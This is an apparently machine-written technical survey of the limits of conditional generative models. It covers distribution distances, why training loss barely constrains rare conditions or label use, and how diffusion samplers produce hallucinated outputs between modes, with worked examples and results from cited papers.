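# Limits of conditional generative models and the reliability of what they generate

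## Conditional generative models and what it means to match a distribution

A conditional generative model takes an input, called the condition, and draws an output at random from a probability distribution learned from examples. The condition can be a class label such as "bird", a written prompt, a black-and-white photograph or an instrument reading. The output can be a picture, text or a forecast. Chatbots and text-to-image systems work this way, so entering the same prompt twice usually produces two different outputs.

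The conditional distribution p(x|c) gives the probability of each output x under condition c, and q(x|c) is the model's approximation to it. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2022), in *Evaluating Aleatoric Uncertainty via Conditional Generative Models*, define such a model as a function G(z, c), where z is random noise independent of c. If we hold c fixed and draw new noise repeatedly, the values of G(z, c) should follow p(x|c). A lemma they adapt from probability theory guarantees that such a function exists under very mild assumptions, even if z is only a list of uniform random numbers. The lemma does not provide a way to find the function from a finite set of examples.

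The model trains on pairs (x, c) to bring q(x|c) close to p(x|c). In *Why Are Conditional Generative Models Better Than Unconditional Ones?*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2022) define the objective as minimizing E[D(p(x|c) ‖ q(x|c))], where D measures the difference between the two distributions and the average weights each condition c by how often it occurs in the data. They explain that a condition helps because it leaves a distribution with fewer modes (clusters of similar, likely outputs with unlikely ones between them), which is easier to fit. Pictures of birds, for example, are less varied than pictures in general. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their diffusion model had a Fréchet inception distance of 3.08 with labels and 6.44 without. This metric compares summary statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

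### Why one best answer will not do

Why use randomness to colour a grey photograph, rather than train a network to output the single best colouring?

The textbook chapter *Conditional Generative Models* gives the example of a T-shirt that comes in teal or pink, equally often, and looks the same in greyscale. A network is trained to predict the shirt's colour by minimising squared error, with teal at −1 and pink at +1 on a colour axis. The average squared error of a prediction m is ½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1, which is smallest at m = 0. The network's best prediction is therefore grey, even though the shirt doesn't come in grey. In general, the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean of the right answers, which may not be a right answer itself.

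In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) showed people a real colour photograph beside a machine-coloured version for one second and asked which was fake. Perfect colouring would fool people on 50% of trials. Their network fooled people on 21% of trials when trained on squared error, and on 32% when trained to predict probabilities over 313 colours for each pixel, with extra weight given to rare colours.

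Separate probabilities for each pixel are still not enough. Suppose the network gives teal a probability of 51% on one patch of the shirt and 49% on the next. Choosing the likelier colour for each pixel then produces a blotchy shirt. The task needs a distribution over whole colourings, but there are too many to list. With ten levels on each of two colour axes, the number of possible colourings for a picture of 256 × 256 pixels has more than 100,000 digits. *Probabilistic Image Colorization* (2017) avoided listing them by choosing colours in sequence, each choice depending on the earlier ones, so that every run gave one coherent colouring among several plausible ones. *Multimodal Image Colorization* (2026) still describes this ambiguity as a central challenge of the field.

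A model that matches the distribution perfectly will colour the shirt teal in half its draws and pink in the other half, so it will be wrong about the particular shirt in the photograph half of the time. The model is trained only to match the distribution, which is different from giving the correct answer.

### How the main families learn and draw

An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, splits the output into pieces and multiplies their conditional probabilities: q(x|c) = q(x₁|c) · q(x₂|x₁, c) · q(x₃|x₁, x₂, c) and so on. In a language model, the pieces are tokens (words or parts of words) and the condition is a prefix to the sequence. Training gives the network the true beginning of a text and adjusts its weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. To generate text, a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats.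 *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) points out that the model continues text from the data during training but continues its own output when in use.

A diffusion model is trained on mixtures √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε of a real example x and Gaussian noise ε. The network learns to predict ε from the mixture, the noise level and the condition. A good prediction also yields the score, the gradient of the log density, which points towards more likely outputs. Sampling starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Flow matching, a related method, draws a straight line from a noise sample z to an example x and trains the network to predict the velocity x − z along that line. Many such lines cross at the same point, so the network learns their average velocity there. To generate an output, a numerical solver starts from a new noise sample and follows the learned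 velocities.

A normalizing flow is an invertible function from noise to data. Inverting it gives the noise that would have produced an example x. The probability density of x is the density of that noise, corrected for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around that point. Training raises this density for the training examples. Generating a sample takes one forward pass through the function. Interest in these models faded around 2021 and returned in 2025, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive results on ImageNet at resolutions up to 256 pixels.

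A conditional generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which turns noise and a condition into an output, and a discriminator, which receives an output with its condition and estimates whether the pair is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and changing the generator to make those estimates less accurate. A pair can look fake because the output is poor or because it does not match the condition, so the generator has to produce good outputs that match their conditions. After training, only the generator is needed, and it produces a sample in a single pass.

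These families differ in whether they supply a likelihood, the probability or density that the model assigns to a given output. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), autoregressive models and normalizing flows give it exactly, diffusion models give a bound or an approximation, and adversarial networks give none. Flow matching is harder to classify because its training objective generally provides no exact likelihood through a change-of-variables formula, as *SRC-Flow* (2026) notes, but one can estimate the density afterwards by integrating along the solver's path. Even an exact likelihood may not be the likelihood of the final output. For example, the 2026 model of Chen and colleagues computes the density of images with noise added, then removes the noise in a separate procedure.

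### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Measuring how close q(x|c) is to p(x|c) requires a distance, and the choice of distance matters a good deal. The simplest comparison is between their supports, where the support of p(x|c) is the set of outputs with positive probability, {x : p(x|c) > 0}. The model may never produce some real outputs, and it may also produce outputs that are not real.

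The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over true outputs, of the log of the ratio between the true and the model probability:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x|c) · log [p(x|c) / q(x|c)]

For continuous outputs, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence depends on the model only through the average of −log q(x|c) over the data, so raising the likelihood of the examples is equivalent to lowering the divergence. Autoregressive models and normalizing flows are trained this way. The divergence is not symmetric, and it is infinite if q assigns zero probability to any set of outputs that has positive probability under p.

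Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, or equivalently the largest disagreement between the two distributions about any set A of outputs:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x|c) − q(x|c)| = max over A of |p(A|c) − q(A|c)|

It runs from 0 to 1, and it ignores what the outputs look like. The Wasserstein distance does take that into account. Treat the probability as a heap of sand and ask for the least work that turns one heap into the other:

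W(p, q) = min over pairings of E[d(x, y)]

Here x follows p, y follows q, d is a distance between two outputs, and a pairing is any way of drawing x and y together. Lai and colleagues stress that this quantity stays informative even when the supports of p and q do not overlap.

A small example shows how far these measures can disagree. Suppose there are three kinds of true image for the condition "bird", and the model assigns the probabilities below.

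| Kind of image | Truth p | Model q |
|---|---|---|
| Perched bird | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Flying bird | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Swimming bird | 0.2 | 0 |
| No bird at all | 0 | 0.05 |

The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.05, so the total variation is 0.25. KL(p‖q) is infinite because the swimming birds contribute 0.2 · log(0.2/0). The Wasserstein distance depends on how different the images are. If every pair of different kinds is at distance 1, it is also 0.25. If the birdless images are instead at distance 3 from every image with a bird, it rises to 0.2 · 1 + 0.05 · 3 = 0.35.

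This model never generates swimming birds, though they exist under p, and 5% of its images contain no bird. KL(p‖q) penalizes the missing kind far more than the birdless images. Moving one percentage point of the model's probability from perched to swimming birds reduces the divergence from infinity to about 0.49 (in natural logarithms), while total variation falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. The birdless images add no term of their own to the divergence, since p gives them zero probability. They affect it only by taking probability away from real birds. A model with all three kinds in the right proportions and 5% birdless images would have a divergence of only 0.05.

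A user can reject a birdless picture at a glance, but can't tell from any single picture that the model never produces swimming birds. Twenty samples without a swimming bird would be good evidence, because a correct model would produce such a run only about 1% of the time.

### Three gaps between the world and an output

When an output is wrong, the fault can lie in any of three places, and they call for different repairs.

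Training data can differ from the world. If photographers seldom took pictures of swimming birds, a model that accurately matches their photographs will seldom generate one. The data can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found photographs for which people judged the machine's colouring to be the real one more often than not, and suspected that the camera's white balance was off in some of them. Training cannot correct these differences, because it measures success against the data.

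Most theory addresses the gap between the data distribution and the learned distribution. This gap arises because the sample is finite, the network can represent only some functions, and the optimisation stops short of the best of them. *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) bounds the total variation distance between a diffusion model's output distribution and the true distribution, with separate terms for these errors. The finite-sample term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. This is an upper bound, so the error in practice may be smaller.

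Finally, what the sampler draws can differ from what the model has learned. A diffusion model learns scores, which the sampler must turn into an image in finitely many steps. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) splits the distance between data and output into three parts: an initialisation error, because sampling starts from pure noise whereas the noised data still carry a trace of the original; the error in the learned score; and a discretisation error from taking steps of finite size. The initialisation and discretisation errors would remain even if the network were perfect. Designers also introduce differences on purpose. The 2016 colouriser sharpened its predicted colour probabilities and output the mean of the result instead of sampling, because the plain mean looked sepia and the most likely colour came out in splotches. The present-day counterpart is guidance,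 a sampling rule that exaggerates the effect of the condition.

These gaps are hard to add up, partly because reducing one can increase another. In the classical bounds that *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* (2026) reviews, adding noise for a longer time T reduces the initialisation error but multiplies the score error by √T. The choice of distance is also limited. Real images may fill only a lower-dimensional part of the space of all pixel arrays, whereas a sampler that adds Gaussian noise spreads its output over the whole space. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is then generally unusable on the raw data, and uses a slightly noised version of the data instead.

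### Unusual conditions and unusual outputs

"Out of distribution" can describe either the condition or the output. An out-of-distribution condition is one that was absent or very rare in training, such as "a glass heron playing chess". The lemma of Huang and colleagues guarantees a match only for conditions that occur, up to a set of probability zero. The training objective weights each condition by its frequency, so a condition that never occurred has no weight. The model's output for that condition is a by-product of what it learned from other conditions.

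An out-of-distribution output is an x outside the support of the data. A model can produce one even under a very ordinary condition such as "bird", for example an image that contains no bird and resembles no photograph. If the model instead produces a flawless photograph of a cat, that image is inside the support of the data as a whole but still impossible under p(x|"bird"). An unusual condition can also lead to an ordinary output. For example, a request for a glass heron might return a very good photograph of a common heron, which is not what the user asked for.

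An output is also not wrong just because it is rare. If one bird in ten thousand is an albino, a model that matches the distribution will draw an albino about once in ten thousand times, and discarding that picture as improbable would be a mistake.

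## What training constrains and what it leaves free

The training loss is an average that weights each condition by its frequency, so a model can be badly wrong under a rare condition and still have a low loss. Suppose a condition makes up 5% of the data and the model's total variation error there is 0.4, which means that the model's probability for some set of outputs is off by 40 percentage points. This adds only 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the average total variation error.

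If the average error, measured in total variation, is at most ε, then the error at a condition with frequency p(c) is at most ε/p(c). For ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.04 for a condition that makes up half of the data and 0.4 for one that makes up 5%. For a condition that makes up 2% or less, the bound is at least 1, which adds no constraint because total variation can't exceed 1.

Theorems about learning usually bound the average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, consider a model that maximizes the likelihood of n independent examples. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

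average total variation error ≤ 3 · √[(log N + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here N is the number of functions needed to cover every distribution in the model family closely from above, so it measures how rich the family is. The theorem assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family and that training finds the exact maximum, which is optimistic for a large network. If we ignore the slow growth of log N with n, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. To lower the guarantee for our 5% condition from 0.4 to 0.1, the average has to fall from 0.02 to 0.005, which takes sixteen times as much data. Collecting more examples of only that condition would need less additional data, though it would reduce the weight of the others.

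### What it costs to ignore a label

A model can also have a low loss while making little use of its condition. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain why with a short calculation. The joint probability of an output and its label is q(x, c) = q(x) · q(c|x), so the average negative log-likelihood splits in two:

E[−log q(x, c)] = E[−log q(x)] + E[−log q(c|x)]

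The first term is the loss on the output alone. The second is the loss on the label given the output, where q(c|x) is the label probability derived from the model by Bayes' rule. If the model ignores the label, q(x|c) is the same for every c, and q(c|x) is the label's frequency. With C equally common labels, the second term is log C. This term can't be negative, so ignoring the label raises the loss by at most log C, or by less if some labels are more common than others. The argument also applies to models trained on q(x|c) alone, since −log q(x|c) differs from −log q(x, c) only by the log frequency of the label, which the network does not affect.

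With ten labels, the label accounts for at most log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, of the loss. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so at 3.5 bits per value (usually called "bits per dimension") the loss for the whole image is about 10,750 bits. The label's share is therefore at most about 0.03%, or 0.001 bits per dimension, which is too little to show up in results reported to two decimal places.

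*Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) reported that conditioning an autoregressive model of ImageNet on class labels made no big difference to the likelihood. A label that picks out one of a thousand classes carries only about 10 bits, or 0.003 bits per colour value. Yet conditioning greatly improved how the samples looked, and samples from different classes were clearly distinct. The log C argument therefore limits how much using the label can lower the loss, but it doesn't imply that the model will ignore the label. A perfectly fitted model would use all of those bits, but a network with limited capacity and training time can often lower its loss more by improving the texture of fur or grass than by using the label.

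The direction of the divergence also matters. Maximum likelihood minimizes KL(p‖q), the divergence from the data to the model. (One sentence in the paper by Fetaya and colleagues reverses this direction, but their section on the training objective gives it correctly.) Under this divergence, the loss for a label is −log q(c|x), which grows without limit as the probability of the true label goes to zero. If the model gives the true label a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 20 bits, six times the loss from ignoring labels altogether. The model can avoid such losses by spreading probability evenly over the labels, which incurs a much smaller loss.

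### Accuracy against likelihood

Fetaya and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice in 2019, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a normalizing flow, computed q(x|c) for a real test image under each of the ten labels, and picked the label with the highest value. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. In a second run, they divided the image term of the loss by the number of colour values but left the label term undivided, which gives the label far more weight. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR10 with an autoregressive model.

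| Model and data | Plain training | Reweighted towards the label |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, MNIST | 96.9% at 0.95 bits per dimension | 99.0% at 1.10 |
| Flow, CIFAR10 | 56.8% at 3.47 | 83.2% at 3.54 |
| Autoregressive, CIFAR10 | 25.5% at 3.05 | 85.8% at 3.34 |

On CIFAR10 the reweighted flow lost 0.07 bits per dimension, or about 215 bits per image, to improve a term that is only about 3.3 bits when the model ignores the label. The loss in likelihood far outweighs the possible gain, so training without reweighting doesn't lead to this tradeoff. The autoregressive model lost about 890 bits per image. A modified flow that reserved a few of its internal dimensions for the label did slightly better on both accuracy and likelihood (84.0% at 3.53 bits per dimension), but the two goals still conflicted.

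Digits are easier because the label accounts for more of the information in the image. At 0.95 bits per dimension, an MNIST image takes about 970 bits to encode, so the label's 3.3 bits are a share roughly ten times as large as on CIFAR10.

The flow's likelihoods aren't comparable with those in other papers because the experimenters padded the images with channels of random noise. The accuracy in the table measures how well the model's densities separate the classes on real photographs, not how often generated images match their labels. The same densities were also poor at flagging unsuitable inputs. Still, 25.5% is strikingly low for a model that generates decent images.

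The same imbalance persists in newer diffusion models. Premkumar (2025), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, shows that an ideal conditional diffusion model stores all the information of an unconditional one plus the mutual information between image and label, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. For models that work directly on pixels, he estimates that this extra part is between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the total. Most of the rest describes fine texture, which different classes largely share. Larger images reduce the label's fraction further, because the number of neighbouring pixels to coordinate grows quickly while the label information can't exceed log C, where C is the number of classes. Between MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the stored information grew about tenfold while the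 label information only doubled. Premkumar thinks this imbalance is why diffusion models sometimes generate images that don't match their condition. His figures for images come from the trained networks themselves and can't be checked against the true values, which are unknown.

He also used an encoder to compress each image into two codes, one for the diffusion model's low-noise steps and one for its high-noise steps. When the first code covered only the lowest tenth of the noise range, the MNIST digits formed clear clusters in the second code and none in the first. The label thus matters early in sampling, when the broad content takes shape, and hardly at all in the final steps. Many image generators run diffusion on compressed images and leave the texture to a separate decoder, so the condition should be a larger share of what the diffusion model has to learn.

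A faint conditioning signal can be enough for a model to generate the right class. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines the vectors that diffusion transformers use to represent class labels. These vectors point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in a few large coordinates, yet the models generate the right classes. The paper hypothesizes that repeated denoising steps amplify the small differences.

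### When one part of the condition gives away another

A long prompt can carry far more information than one of ten labels, so the log C argument is somewhat weaker for prompts. But the same calculation applies to each part of a condition. Ignoring one part raises the training loss by at most the uncertainty about that part that remains once the other parts are known. This uncertainty can be close to zero however long the prompt is.

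Robot control provides the clearest recent case. A vision-language-action model receives a camera image v and a written instruction ℓ, and generates an action a. *LangForce* (2026) writes the information that the instruction and the action share, given the image, as

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. In typical training data the scene all but determines the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives the example of a drawer: if one is in view, the instruction is probably to open it or close it. H(ℓ|v) is then small, and a model that looks only at the image has almost the same loss as one that reads the words. *LangForce* goes further and concludes that ordinary imitation can't teach the model to depend on the instruction at all. That seems too strong unless the entropy is exactly zero. Wherever the same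 view occurs with both "open" and "close", reading the instruction still lowers the loss.

The shortcut is hard to notice in ordinary testing. *LA4VLA* (2026) gave a model opposite instructions and compared the resulting movements. With the image from the recorded task, the model appeared to follow instructions well, scoring 0.95 on one of the paper's measures. With a different image of the same scene, the score fell to 0.37, and the endpoints of the movements were no longer clearly separated.

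Changes to training may help. *LangForce* adds a reward for actions that are more likely given the instruction than given the image alone. *APT* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training a randomly initialized action network jointly with the vision-language model, and trains in two stages instead. Data that pairs the same scene with many different instructions would address the cause directly by raising H(ℓ|v).

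### From the average to a single measurement

When the condition is a continuous measurement, such as a blurred photograph or a set of sensor readings, any exact value has probability zero, so the bound ε/p(c) is useless. The model could be wrong at the one measurement a doctor or an engineer cares about without changing its average error.

Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, show what else we need to assume. They study inverse problems, where the task is to recover x from a noisy measurement c made up of n numbers. The bound for a particular measurement c* rests on these quantities:

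- ε is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between p(x|c) and q(x|c), averaged over measurements.
- M limits how fast the true distribution p(x|c) changes with c near c*. If c moves by a distance s, p(x|c) moves by at most M · s in Wasserstein distance.
- L is the corresponding limit for the model. It comes from an assumption about the generator's derivative with respect to the measurement.
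- a is the probability density of measurements at c*, which must be positive, and K is the steepest slope of that density anywhere.

The proof is short. Draw a ball of radius r around c*, with r no larger than a/2K. The density can't drop below a/2 inside it, so the ball has probability at least S · rⁿ · a/2, where S is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Somewhere in the ball, the model's error must be at most 2ε/(S · a · rⁿ), because otherwise the ball alone would push the average above ε. Moving from that point to c* changes the error by at most (L + M) · r. Hence

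W(p(x|c*), q(x|c*)) ≤ (L + M) · r + 2ε / (S · a · rⁿ)

As the ball shrinks, the first term shrinks but the second grows without bound. For ε ≤ 1, setting r = ε^(1/(n+1)) · a/2K makes both terms shrink at the same rate, ε^(1/(n+1)), which depends on the dimension n.

| Numbers in the measurement, n | Factor ε^(1/(n+1)) at ε = 0.01 | ε needed for a factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 10⁻¹¹ |
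| 100 | 0.96 | 10⁻¹⁰¹ |

Even a 10 × 10-pixel greyscale image has n = 100. Here, reducing the average error a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, improves the guarantee at a single measurement by 4%.

The constants can loosen the bound even more than the factor does. S, which is in the denominator, is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ at n = 100. A better choice of r offsets this, but only once ε is already extremely small. Fixing r at a/2K makes the second term proportional to ε, but then the first term never shrinks. The bound also becomes uninformative as a approaches zero, so it gives no useful guarantee for out-of-distribution conditions.

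Altekrüger and colleagues call their result a worst-case bound and leave open whether any real problem comes close to it, so none of this shows that models do badly on single measurements. They also prove that if the average error goes to zero while L stays bounded, the error goes to zero at every measurement with positive density. But training does not ensure that L stays bounded, and they point out that a generator may need a large L to be expressive enough. In their experiment, on a two-dimensional toy problem, they check only that the average Wasserstein distance falls as the training loss falls. Someone with a single measurement has to rely on smoothness as well as a low loss. Similarly, coverage guarantees that hold only on average over conditions do not guarantee coverage for a particular condition.

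### Why conditions usually help all the same

Still, conditional models usually generate better samples than unconditional ones. One reason is that each condition leaves a simpler distribution to fit. Bao and colleagues also point to the flexibility of a conditional network. It becomes a slightly different model for each condition, so its overall output is a mixture of many models and can take shapes that a single one can't. They prove that the conditional model ends up strictly closer to the whole distribution than an unconditional one if adjusting only the condition's vector always fits p(x|c) better than it fits p(x). The proof assumes unlimited data and a free choice of vector for each condition, and its main premise is hard to verify outside simple cases such as mixtures of Gaussians.

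Human labels aren't essential for this. The same researchers extracted features from unlabelled images, clustered the images by these features, and used the cluster number as the condition. On CIFAR10, ten clusters gave a Fréchet inception distance of 2.23, compared with 2.24 for the true labels and 2.72 for no condition. On ImageNet, a thousand clusters gave a distance of 3.94, achieving about three quarters of the improvement from the true labels. Clustering the raw pixels worked much worse, because each cluster contained objects of many classes and was hardly simpler than the whole dataset.

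These gains are compatible with the tiny effect of labels on likelihood. Texture dominates the likelihood, whereas the Fréchet distance compares features from an image-recognition network, which depend much more on what the picture shows. But the distance here compares all samples with all data, regardless of label. If cats and dogs are equally common, a model that draws both perfectly but swaps the labels gets the same score as a correct one.

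Conditioning also divides the data, so each condition has fewer examples. *PixelCNN++* (2017), which introduced the kind of autoregressive model in the table above, reports that class labels made overfitting on CIFAR10 harder to avoid. Sharing one network across conditions partly compensates for this. In the examples that Wang and colleagues work out, training one model on k classes instead of k separate models multiplies the error bound by √(1 − β(k − 1)/k), where β runs from 0 for classes with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. With ten classes and β = 0.9, the factor is 0.44. They then trained diffusion models on 3 or 10 ImageNet classes with 500 or 1,000 images each. The joint model had a lower average Fréchet distance in all eight comparisons, by 1% to 10%, and its advantage was larger when there were more classes or the classes were more similar.

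At β = 0 the factor is 1, so sharing does not improve the bound. Training therefore constrains a rare condition least when it resembles nothing else in the data, because the condition has little weight in the loss and the other conditions contribute little to learning it.

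## Samples between real alternatives and between known conditions

A model can produce impossible outputs even for a condition that is common in its training data. Image generators became known for drawing hands with six fingers, although photographs of hands nearly always show five. One explanation is the way a diffusion model's network interpolates the score, which steers every sampling step, between different kinds of real output.

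### How the score removes noise

Consider a condition whose outputs are single numbers. Half of them lie close to 1 and half close to 2, and each mode is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05. If we rescale the noisy training values so that the modes stay at 1 and 2, each is y = x + s · ε, where s is the noise level and ε is standard Gaussian noise. Predicting ε is equivalent to predicting D(y), the average of all the real values that could have produced y, weighted by their probabilities. The score follows from it:

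score(y) = (D(y) − y) / s²

At each sampling step, the network computes D(y), and the sampler moves y part of the way towards D(y) and lowers s. While s is large, y carries little information about x, so D(y) stays close to 1.5, the mean of all the data. As s shrinks, D(y) moves towards 1 or 2.

The value 1.5 is a compromise like the grey T-shirt. It does no harm early on, because later steps can correct it. By the last steps the compromise has to disappear, so that a sample at 1.49 goes to 1 and a sample at 1.51 goes to 2. Let u = y − 1.5 be the distance from the midpoint and v = √(0.05² + s²) the spread of each noisy mode. The exact score is then

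score(y) = [0.5 · tanh(0.5u / v²) − u] / v²

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The S becomes steeper as the noise falls. In the table, a mode counts as plausible if there is at least a 2% chance that y came from it.

| Spread v of each noisy mode | Width of the zone where both modes are plausible | Slope of the score at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 131 |
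| 0.1 | 0.08 | 2,400 |
| 0.05 (no noise left) | 0.02 | 39,600 |

At v = 0.5 the two modes have merged into one peak. With no noise left, the score jumps from −189 at 1.49 to +189 at 1.51. A network that spreads this jump over ten times the distance gives a score of only −35 at 1.49, less than a fifth of the correct size. The sample still moves towards 1, but sampling may end while it is still in the gap between the modes.

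Training does little to prevent this. The loss weights each noisy value by how often it occurs, just as it weights conditions, and at low noise almost no values fall in the gap. At v = 0.1, the midpoint is five standard deviations from either mode, and only about three noisy examples in ten million cross it. The learned score in the gap therefore depends largely on how the network interpolates between the two sides.

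### Mode interpolation

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) named this failure and gave the first systematic evidence for it in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They call an output a hallucination if its density under the true distribution is zero or negligible, and the word has that meaning here for all generated images and numbers.

Their simplest experiment used three modes, at 1, 2 and 3, again with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model with 1,000 noise levels on 50,000 values and drew 100 million samples. A correct model would place only about one sample in 500 million more than six standard deviations from its mode, so the gaps between modes should have been empty. The trained model put samples there, though fewer at greater distances from a mode. More training data and more denoising steps each made these samples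 rarer. When they moved the mode at 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2.

The most direct evidence for the role of smoothing came from replacing the learned score with the exact one. The same sampling process then produced no samples between the modes. In plots, the two scores differed most in the gaps between modes during roughly the last 20 steps, where the learned score changed too gradually.

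With 25 modes on a square grid, the stray samples lay only between nearest neighbours. Rotating the grid into a diamond rotated the pattern of strays with it.

Images are harder to fit into this account. Aithal and colleagues made a dataset of black-and-white pictures with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared with probability one half. About 5% of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice, which never happens in the data. They looked for the interpolation in the network's internal activations, because a picture with two squares isn't a pixel-by-pixel average of real pictures. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, the two-square pictures lay between two groups of pictures that had one square in different places. Such maps distort distances, so this is suggestive at best.

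They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It generated some hands with six to eight fingers and others with fingers missing. This counts against the idea that generators fail at hands only because hands in ordinary photographs are small or partly hidden, but it doesn't show that a smoothed score causes the extra fingers.

### Why noise in the sampler helps

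Different samplers can use the same trained network. The original sampler, DDPM ("denoising diffusion probabilistic model"), adds fresh noise at each step. DDIM ("denoising diffusion implicit model") adds none, so the starting noise determines the output. DDIM also usually needs far fewer steps.

To go from noise level s to a lower level s′, DDIM keeps a fraction s′/s of the distance between y and D(y). DDPM keeps only (s′/s)² of that distance and then adds noise with standard deviation s′ · √(1 − (s′/s)²). When a step halves the noise level, DDIM keeps half of the distance and DDPM keeps a quarter. With an exact score and infinitely small steps, the two samplers produce the same distribution at every noise level.

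In practice they don't. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, explain the difference for Gaussian modes that are equally common and far apart. They prove that a DDIM sample quickly approaches the line segment between its two nearest modes, after which only its motion along that segment matters. At the midpoint the pulls of the two modes cancel. This balance is unstable, like that of a pencil on its tip, and a small displacement grows at a rate governed by

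λ = ℓ² / (4v²) − 1

where ℓ is the distance between the modes and v is the spread of each noisy mode, as before. In the example with modes at 1 and 2, λ rises from 0 at v = 0.5 to 99 when no noise is left.

However, if a sample starts at distance d from the midpoint and its displacement grows at an exponential rate of at most Λ, it needs at least log(r/d)/Λ units of time to get a distance r away. If d is a hundredth of r, that is about 4.6/Λ. A deterministic sampler that runs for less time than this leaves the sample in the gap.

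The fresh noise that DDPM adds moves the sample off the balance point, and the nearer mode then pulls it in. Ashiq and colleagues bound the probability that a DDPM sample still ends near the midpoint. One part of the bound covers samples that never leave the neighbourhood, and it shrinks exponentially as the total added noise grows. The other part covers samples that leave and return, and it is small only if the pull of the modes is strong compared with the noise, so the result doesn't mean that more noise is always better.

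They tested this on a grid of 25 modes, drawing 100,000 samples with each sampler from the same trained network. DDIM left considerably more samples between modes. The difference persisted when DDIM took many small steps instead of a few large ones, so skipped steps can't be the whole cause. They then started both samplers on the segment between two modes, with nine DDIM steps remaining. DDIM samples that started within 0.15ℓ of the midpoint got stuck before reaching a mode, while DDPM samples from the same region failed less often. Adding a few DDPM steps to a DDIM run also reduced failures.

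Ashiq and colleagues use the exact score in their proofs, and so argue that mode interpolation doesn't depend on smoothing. This overstates the disagreement with the 2024 experiments in one respect. The trapping result describes what happens to a sample already close to the midpoint, not how often samples get there. With an exact score, the right starting noise and infinitely small steps, DDIM reproduces the true distribution, so almost no starting noise leads into the gap. Some imperfection has to bring more samples into the trap or weaken the push out of it, and a smoothed score can do both. Ashiq and colleagues show that the trap persists when the score contains errors, but leave a full account of that case to later work.

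### How much probability leaks

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, relate the smoothness of the score to the density that a model must leave in a gap. The argument is short. The score is the slope of the log density, so a bounded score limits how fast the density can fall. Take a point x at distance δ from a region where the model's density is at least C. If the score has size at most S at the edge of the region and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the log density falls by at most Sδ + Lδ²/2 on the way to x. Hence

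q(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

L is called the Lipschitz constant of the score, and a smaller L means a smoother score.

The mode at 1 has an edge at 1.1, where the score has size 40. Between 1.1 and 1.3, the true score has a slope of size 400, so the lower bound on the density at 1.3 is C · e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷ · C. A Gaussian's density falls by exactly this factor. If the network's score has a slope of size at most 100, its density at 1.3 is at least C · e⁻¹⁰, about 400 times as high.

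This is a lower bound, so a small L means some probability must fall in the gap. A large L doesn't prevent this, because the score can be steep in the wrong places. The argument also assumes that the learned score is exactly the slope of the outputs' log density, which training doesn't ensure.

Bhosale and colleagues varied the smoothness of the learned score in a one-dimensional experiment with three modes. A stronger penalty on large network weights made the score smoother and put more samples in the gaps between the modes. Training on fewer examples had the same effect.

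### What sharpening the score achieves

Their remedy, variance-guided score modulation, adds a training penalty wherever the score's estimated slope is small, with most weight on the low noise levels. Computing the full matrix of slopes for an image takes too much computation, so they estimate part of it from the variances that the network predicts for each denoising step. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated outputs with and without the penalty for two unconditional models, one that works directly on pixels and one that works on compressed images.

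| Data | Pixel model | Compressed-image model |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.3 → 5.2 | 19.7 → 16.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4.5 → 3.5 | 1.8 → 0.3 |
| Three shapes | 29.5 → 3.0 | 7.2 → 4.7 |
| Playing cards | 22.4 → 2.3 | 17.6 → 7.6 |
| Chess positions | 71.0 → 56.0 | 11.7 → 9.3 |

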